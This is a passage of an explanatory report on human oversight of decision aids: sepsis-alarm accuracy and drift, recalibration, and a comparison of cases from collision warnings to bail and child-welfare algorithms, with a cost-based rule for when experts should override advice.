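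Because few patients develop sepsis in any given 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alarms for each case that began in that time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* how easy this is to miss in the usual statistics. At three hospitals around Boston, the model's AUC was 0.86 when they counted each patient once, using the highest score. When they counted the scores hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62 and false alarms for each true one rose from six to 24.

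The hourly figures are closer to what a nurse experiences, but they may be unusually poor because Tuttle and colleagues tested the model without training it on local records. In similar analyses of locally trained models, Wong and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84.

The mix of patients also affects the results. At Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 across all patients but only 0.75 among those admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of all patients had gone home from the emergency department, and most of them were probably easy to rank as low-risk.

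### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less as alarms repeat. *From model failure to system harm* reports this pattern for clinical alerts in general. If a nurse spends 30 seconds on each alarm and 24 are false for each true one, finding one true alarm takes about 12 minutes. Teaching the nurse to ignore alarms may do more harm than the lost time. Checking the patient usually shows quickly that the alarm was false, so the nurse, relying on expert intuition, comes to dismiss the next one as noise, even when it is right.

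Many hospitals silence further alarms for several hours after the first. In Tuttle and colleagues' analysis, an eight-hour silence reduced the AUC to 0.53, little better than chance. A false alarm in the morning could suppress a correct one for the same patient that afternoon.

Hospitals that still use the first version of the model do not benefit from the improvements in the second. In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

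### Detecting drift

A model's performance can drift gradually or drop suddenly. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found only minor drift before the pandemic in a model that the US veterans' health service uses. It recommends regular audits, similar to the safety monitoring of drugs. Okunola writes in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* that regulators encourage hospitals to monitor their models but do not specify how, and that many hospitals lack the equipment and expertise.

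The simplest check is to count alarms. Across the 24 hospitals, daily alarms rose from 911 in the second week after the first COVID-19 case to 1,042 in the third and 1,363 in the fourth. A weekly count would have shown the increase within a month, but not whether the extra alarms were correct.

To find that out, a hospital must compare alarms with what happened to patients. This is hard because a correct alarm can look false if doctors act on it and prevent the harm it predicted. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) try to solve this problem in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. Wong and colleagues note that the definition of sepsis they used depends partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts those orders can look correct even when it is wrong.

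A hospital can avoid both problems by running a model silently before introducing it. Mass General Brigham trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own patient visits. It then ran the model for almost six months without showing staff the scores, and checked its performance every week. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift, but six months is short, and the checks would have to continue after the alarms went live.

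### Recalibrating a model or switching it off

When a model drifts, *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management* recommends starting with a simple correction and retraining the model only if that fails. The simple correction, called recalibration, adjusts the predicted odds with two numbers, *a* and *b*:

ln(new odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(old odds)

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of sepsis, but only 5% develop it. The odds should be 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 9, so the hospital could multiply everyone's odds by 9/19, or about 0.47. This means setting *a* to −0.75 and leaving *b* at 1. A predicted risk of 40% would then become 24%. The order of the patients stays the same, so recalibration can correct risks that are too high or too low but cannot fix a wrong ranking. Epic's scores are not direct probabilities, so a hospital that uses them might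 move the alarm threshold instead.

A model can need recalibration even when it still seems to rank patients well. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicted which emergency patients would need a bed. Its AUC, which measures ranking, was 0.86 on its training data and about 0.88 over the next six years. But the error in its forecast of the number of beds needed grew from almost zero to about seven a day. Retraining the model every six months improved the AUC slightly, and retraining every three months was no better.

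Hospitals can also decide in advance when to reject or withdraw a model. *AEGIS*, a research prototype that its developers tested on public sepsis data, rejects an updated model if it catches fewer than 65% of cases. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* advises hospitals to name a clinical owner for each model and agree on warning signs, such as a rise in false alarms, before they start using it.

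The London Fire Brigade had no clear condition for withdrawing its "stay put" advice. A hospital could set one for its sepsis alarm, such as this hypothetical rule, "pause the alarm if the share of patients who trigger it doubles within six weeks". In the 24 hospitals, that share had more than doubled by the fourth week after the first case, about when Michigan acted on its nurses' complaints. During a pause, however, patients lose any useful warnings. That loss was probably small with Epic's first version, but it would be larger with a model that often warned staff before they suspected sepsis.

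### What staff at the bedside can notice

Clinical staff can notice problems that the people who run a model can't see from scores and alarm counts alone. In April 2020, a nurse could have noticed that the alarm kept going off for people with COVID-19 whom the team was already treating for it. Staff may also know that a ward has started ordering lactate tests for every new patient, so an order no longer means a doctor is worried. Finlayson and colleagues ask clinicians to report such changes in practice, along with new record templates, unfamiliar groups of patients and predictions that conflict with their own judgement.

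Nurses are less able to judge how accurate the alarm is. If 13% of alarms are right, as with the second version at Michigan, there is about a one in four chance that all ten of the next alarms a nurse sees will be false. If the model deteriorated until only 6.5% were right, the chance would be about one in two. Ten false alarms in a row are therefore weak evidence that the model has deteriorated. Staff may also never learn about patients who developed sepsis on another ward without an alarm.

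A hospital needs both kinds of evidence. If several nurses report that the alarm keeps flagging the same kind of patient, the hospital's analysts can check the records of all such patients within days. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making these reports easy to send and telling senders what the hospital did about them. A nurse who never hears back has little reason to report the next problem and may start ignoring the alarm.

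## When to follow, when to override and how to present advice: the cases compared

The nine cases range from commands that pilots must obey within seconds to alarms about an illness that develops over hours.

| Case | Time available | Who had the better information | Form of the advice | Whose picture was stale or wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire commanders (no AI) | Often under a minute | The officer at the fire | None | Possibly officers who had learned on slower fires | Quick decisions, mostly by recognition; nobody scored them |
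| Vincennes and Patriot (no modern AI) | Under four minutes; about one minute | Vincennes: the combat system. Patriot: neither crew nor computer | Vincennes: data on a screen. Patriot: a target labelled as a missile | Vincennes: the crew's. Patriot: the computer's | 290 deaths; three deaths |
| Icing warnings (researchers set the advice) | Seconds | The display when it was right, the pilot's senses when it was wrong | A description or a command | The display's, 30% of the time | Fewer stalls with right advice, far more with wrong advice |
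| Collision warnings (fixed rules) | 15 to 35 seconds | TCAS | A command | The controller's, at Überlingen | 71 deaths after one crew obeyed the controller |
| Cardiac arrest alerts (AI) | A minute or two | The AI was usually faster, but dispatchers raised fewer false alarms | A description without reasons | The AI's, in four of five alerts | No clear change in recognition |
| Trauma teams (researchers set the advice) | About two minutes | Neither, clearly | A summary, then a recommendation | Many early answers and a quarter of the recommendations | Clinicians kept most wrong answers despite correct advice |
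| Doctors given wrong advice (AI, some errors planted) | Ten seconds to over 12 minutes | It varied from case to case | Diagnoses, ratings and estimates | The AI's, in the cases with errors | Experience helped, but doctors still followed much wrong advice |
| Grenfell Tower (no AI) | Minutes, while the stairs were still usable | The control room, from residents' calls | A standing instruction | The instruction and the building records | 72 deaths |
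| Sepsis alarms (AI) | Hours for the illness, seconds for each alarm | Often the staff, who already suspected sepsis | A warning of possible sepsis | The model's | 43% more alarms among 35% fewer patients |

A general instruction to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would have made some of these cases worse, because sometimes a person was wrong and sometimes a machine or a rule was. On the Vincennes, at Überlingen and at Grenfell, the person deciding lacked correct information that someone else had.

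### The override rule

Let *p* be the chance that the aid is right, *F* the cost of following wrong advice and *O* the cost of overriding right advice. The expected costs are:

following = (1 − *p*) × *F*

overriding = *p* × *O*

Overriding is better when *p* × *O* is less than (1 − *p*) × *F*. Moving the *p* terms to one side gives *p* × (*F* + *O*) < *F*, so the expert should override when:

*p* < *F* ÷ (*F* + *O*)

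The kitchen call was an example of this, with *F* at 1, *O* at 10 and a threshold of 1/11.

Experts often notice something the aid cannot, and they need to adjust *p* for it. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour. The expert then sees a cue that is eight times as likely when the aid is wrong as when it is right. Dividing the odds by eight gives 9 to 8, so *p* falls to 9/17, or about 0.53. If following wrong advice is as bad as overriding right advice, the threshold is 0.5 and the expert should follow. If it is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.75 and the expert should override, even though the advice is still slightly more likely to be right.

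The same arithmetic shows how strong a cue has to be. This table gives the number of times likelier it must be when the aid is wrong:

| How often the aid is right | Following wrongly is three times as bad | Both mistakes are equally bad | Overriding wrongly is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | No cue needed | 2.3 | 23 |
| 90% | 3 | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 33 | 99 | 990 |

When an aid is reliable and wrongly ignoring it would be disastrous, an expert would almost never have good enough grounds to override it. The expert would have to notice something 990 times more likely when the aid is wrong than when it is right, and very little that a person can notice in ten seconds meets that standard.

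The percentage in the first column must be the aid's current reliability for the kind of advice it is giving. For an alarm, that is the positive predictive value, which was only 17.8% in Copenhagen. An outdated model also makes people start from the wrong figure. Suppose an aid's reliability has dropped unnoticed from 90% to 70%. The cue in the example then lowers the odds from 7:3 to 7:24, so *p* is about 0.23. An expert who still assumes 90% reliability puts it at 0.53. If the two possible errors are equally serious, that expert follows advice that is wrong more than three times out of four.

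### What the rule leaves out

Experts rarely know these numbers. A fire officer may be sure that a hot, quiet room is a bad sign without knowing whether such a room is 8 or 80 times more likely when the plan is failing. Confidence is a poor substitute for that number, so the rule is more useful to people who write procedures and plan training than to someone with ten seconds to decide.

An expert can also count the same evidence twice. A doctor who rejects a high sepsis score because the patient is young may be making a mistake if the score already accounts for age.

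The rule offers only two choices, but an expert can sometimes wait for more evidence. In the example with unequal losses, overriding has an expected loss of 0.53, where a wrong override is a loss of 1. If one more question would settle the matter for certain, it is worth asking as long as the loss from the delay is less than 0.53. Real checks are seldom conclusive, so they usually justify less delay. The harm from delay can also grow quickly, as it did when smoke entered Grenfell's stairs.

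### Broken legs and real overrides

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl gave an example of when to reject a formula that is usually reliable. An equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the equation to include, and this one almost rules out a trip to the cinema, so the original 90% hardly matters.

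Every case has some unusual feature, and an expert who treats each one as a decisive "broken leg" will override the AI's advice far too often.

Some of the best evidence that people can override well comes from a software fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced an algorithm that used public records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a very high risk that a child would be removed from home, workers could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers could later calculate the correct one.

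Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. They were worse at catching scores that were too high, investigating 66% of all reports that carried the supervisor requirement and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Workers may consider it worse to leave a child in danger than to visit a family needlessly, which may explain some of the difference in how well they caught the two kinds of error.

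De-Arteaga and colleagues believe it helped that workers could still see the original records, which contained the correct history. The workers had also learned to read those records before the algorithm arrived, so newer staff might do worse. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and even the corrected scores are only predictions. But the visits provide some independent support for the corrected scores. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the rest.

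Judges did much worse when deciding whom to release before trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared the judges of a large American city with the algorithm that advised them. Because judges who release more people usually see more of them miss court or face a new arrest, the researchers estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge. They could not observe what detained people would have done if released, but the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could estimate this from the results of stricter and more lenient judges.

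Overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. Most judges therefore resembled the fourth expert in the first worked example, who could not tell which recommendations were bad.

The other 10% beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience, so neither explains their success. They seem to have made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to characteristics such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a serious violent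 offence while on release. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cautions that the sample had only 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a different result. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) showed a judge an algorithm's bail recommendations in some cases and withheld them in others. The judge's decisions differed from 30% of the hidden recommendations and 24% of the visible ones. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge more accurate. But the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on too many people who would have caused no trouble.

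The two studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues kept the release rate the same, so they measured only whether judges or the algorithm better identified risky defendants. In Wisconsin, the algorithm was generally harsher than the judge, which counted against it. A judge may override because the algorithm's prediction about the defendant seems wrong, which is a disagreement about *p*. Or the judge may think needless detention is worse than the algorithm's designers did, which is a disagreement about *F* and *O*. Better predictions can resolve only the disagreement about *p*.

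An algorithm can also help people who do not follow it closely. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of child-protection workers could consult a risk score for some families. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them effort searching a family's history and helped them concentrate on what had changed. The score predicted whether a child would enter foster care, but the workers could also consider whether a visit would help.

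Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, though legal and practical constraints kept them from testing the algorithm alone. Human supervision does not always work so well. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people overseeing an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

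All of these decisions took longer than a few seconds. The Allegheny workers had time to look through records, and the teams in the later trial had about five members who discussed each family. An expert with ten seconds can't do either, and may find it much harder to spot the fact that shows the aid is wrong.

### Overrides within seconds

Collision warnings provide some evidence on faster decisions, although even counting the overrides is difficult. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reported that after eight seconds pilots were following only 38% of first commands, and 34% of the aircraft were moving the opposite way. But pilots have five seconds to react, and an aircraft in level flight then needs about three more to reach the required rate of descent. A pilot who responded correctly could still be counted as not following the command, especially if the aircraft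 was climbing when the command came. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) added a second method to allow for this delay, which may help explain why the more recent European figure is 55%.

Pilots report far fewer failures than appear on radar. EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots, who said they had not followed 15% of commands. The most common reason, at 45%, was that they had seen the other aircraft. Some pilots may have forgotten or concealed an override, but the gap also suggests that many of the failures on radar were slow or clumsy attempts to obey.

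Seeing the other aircraft is much weaker evidence than learning about a broken leg, even if it feels similar, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical distance when pilots followed the command correctly than when they did not.

Ambulance dispatchers in London also showed no clear skill at overriding. Their software used fixed rules, not AI, to recommend a priority for each call. Patients whose priority they raised were about as likely to need an emergency run to hospital as patients whose recommended priority they accepted. But the numbers were small, so the true odds for the first group could have been anywhere from a third as high as for the second to more than twice as high. IAED Journal, published by the organisation behind the dispatch protocol, still argues that dispatch centres should consider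 overrides within "very specific guidelines" because unusual circumstances occur.

### What to decide before the emergency

Obeying collision warnings works only if everyone has agreed to do so in advance. EUROCONTROL (2002) describes an incident in which a controller told a Boeing 737 to descend. A few seconds later, the crew of an aircraft approaching it almost head-on received a TCAS instruction to descend too. Two crews and a controller cannot negotiate in the time left, so regulators have to decide beforehand which instruction takes priority and list the exceptions.

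The Patriot shootdowns showed that a lack of time is not enough to justify obedience. Before making any command mandatory, an organisation should work out what would happen if people obeyed it when it was wrong. It should also check whether the conditions the command depends on could stop holding during an emergency, as they did at Grenfell.

Sometimes an organisation can automate part of a decision and leave the rest to the expert, for example by sending an ambulance after every cardiac arrest alert but letting the dispatcher decide about compressions. Another middle course is to require a supervisor's approval for some overrides, as Allegheny County did. This gives a second person a chance to catch a bad override, but it is impractical when there are only ten seconds to decide.

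When experts can perceive something important that the aid cannot, and have had the practice and feedback to know what it means, they should usually decide. The case for letting them decide is even stronger if wrongly following the aid would do irreversible harm. But the bail study suggests that some experts use this freedom much better than others, and their colleagues might not be able to identify the better ones by their experience or confidence.

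One doctor's record may not quickly show whether their overrides are better than chance. Suppose a doctor overrides an aid 20 times in a year and is right 12 times. Someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about a quarter of the time. A hospital could learn more by combining many doctors' overrides and sorting them by reason. It might find that "the scan is of the wrong patient" is nearly always a good reason to override and "the patient looks well" is not, and then teach doctors the difference.

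People also need to know in advance who will be held responsible for the result, because the prospect of blame can change what they do. Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, possibly because judges felt less exposed if something went wrong. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the algorithm's predictions had not changed, so the judges were responding to the recommendation itself. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, but the rate of missed hearings and new arrests barely changed.

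The override rule shows how blame can distort a decision. In the example, wrongly following the advice was weighted 3 and wrongly overriding it 1, so the expert should have overridden at a *p* of 0.53. If the expert also expects a personal penalty of 2 for wrongly overriding, but none for wrongly following, the expert's threshold falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 1 + 2), or 0.5. The expert then follows the advice, and the patient or passenger bears the extra risk.

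Managers can reduce this distortion by reviewing bad decisions in the same way whether the person followed the aid or overrode it. They should ask what the person could reasonably have known at the time. The organisation that chose the aid should answer for its accuracy and for keeping it current, since nobody at the scene can check either. Someone who obeys a mandatory command should not be punished if it turns out to be false, or the next person may hesitate.

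### How to present the advice

The cases suggest several ways to improve a display. Researchers have tested only some of them, and the examples here are invented:

| Proposal | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the age of the data | "Altitude 36,000 ft, 12 seconds old" | Inferred from Überlingen, the Vincennes and Grenfell |
| Say what the expert should notice if the advice is right | "Ice on tail: expect shaking in the controls" | Inferred from the plastics factory fire and the icing experiment |
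| State when the advice lapses | "Stay put unless fire outside passes floor 8" | Inferred from Grenfell |
| Stay silent when the advice comes too late | No transfusion advice once the transfusion is complete | Inferred from the trauma experiment |
| Describe the situation if a wrong command would be disastrous | "Ice on tail", without "pull back" | Tested with 27 pilots |
| Keep the original information available | The family's records beside the risk score | Seen to work in Allegheny County, but not tested separately |

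The age of the data matters most when the situation changes quickly. On the Vincennes, the note "area last moved 90 seconds ago" might have made the crewman doubt that the military code came from the approaching aircraft. But showing the age of all the data would make the screen hard to read, so designers might show it only when the data is old enough to affect the decision. For a learned model, the equivalent could be the date of its training data or a warning that the present case is unlike that data.

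Telling experts what they should notice if the advice is right gives them a quick way to check it. A pilot who reads "expect shaking in the controls" and feels nothing has a reason to doubt that there is ice on the tail. But naming a sign may also make people imagine it, as may have happened when crew on the Vincennes reported that the aircraft was descending. The sign should be hard to mistake, and it should come from a different source than the aid's data. If the aid and the expert both rely on the same faulty sensor, the check will make wrong advice look right.

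The condition that ends an instruction must be something a person at the scene can observe. "Unless conditions change" would have been little use to Grenfell's first commander. TCAS announces when a conflict is over, so pilots do not have to guess how long a command applies. With a standing instruction, someone must have the job of watching for the condition and the authority to act on it.

Silence is the riskiest of these proposals because people may take it to mean that all is well. TCAS reduces this risk by stopping its commands at known heights, which crews can learn. In a hospital, the screen could show "no advice: data incomplete" instead of going blank. Advice can also still help after the expert has chosen. In the trauma experiment, late but correct recommendations changed 15 wrong answers. A better cut-off is when the expert can no longer change or reverse the action. The aid should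 still record its advice so that staff can compare it with the outcome.

Withholding advice can also prevent needless interruptions. Airbus has developed a function that reduces the number of collision-avoidance commands that pilots in congested airspace are likely to consider unnecessary.

*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that changing the traffic display had no significant effect on whether pilots complied, whereas a training programme was effective. When the aircraft carried out commands automatically, full compliance rose overall but was much worse for commands to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend regular simulator training with realistic scenarios that pilots do not know in advance.

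Researchers could test the inferred proposals in the same kind of simulator. For example, half the dispatchers could see "probable cardiac arrest", while the other half also saw "expect gasping or no breaths". Both groups would have ten seconds to decide, and some alerts would be wrong. The researchers would need to analyse responses to right and wrong alerts separately to see whether the extra message improved dispatchers' judgement or only made them more likely to follow the alerts.
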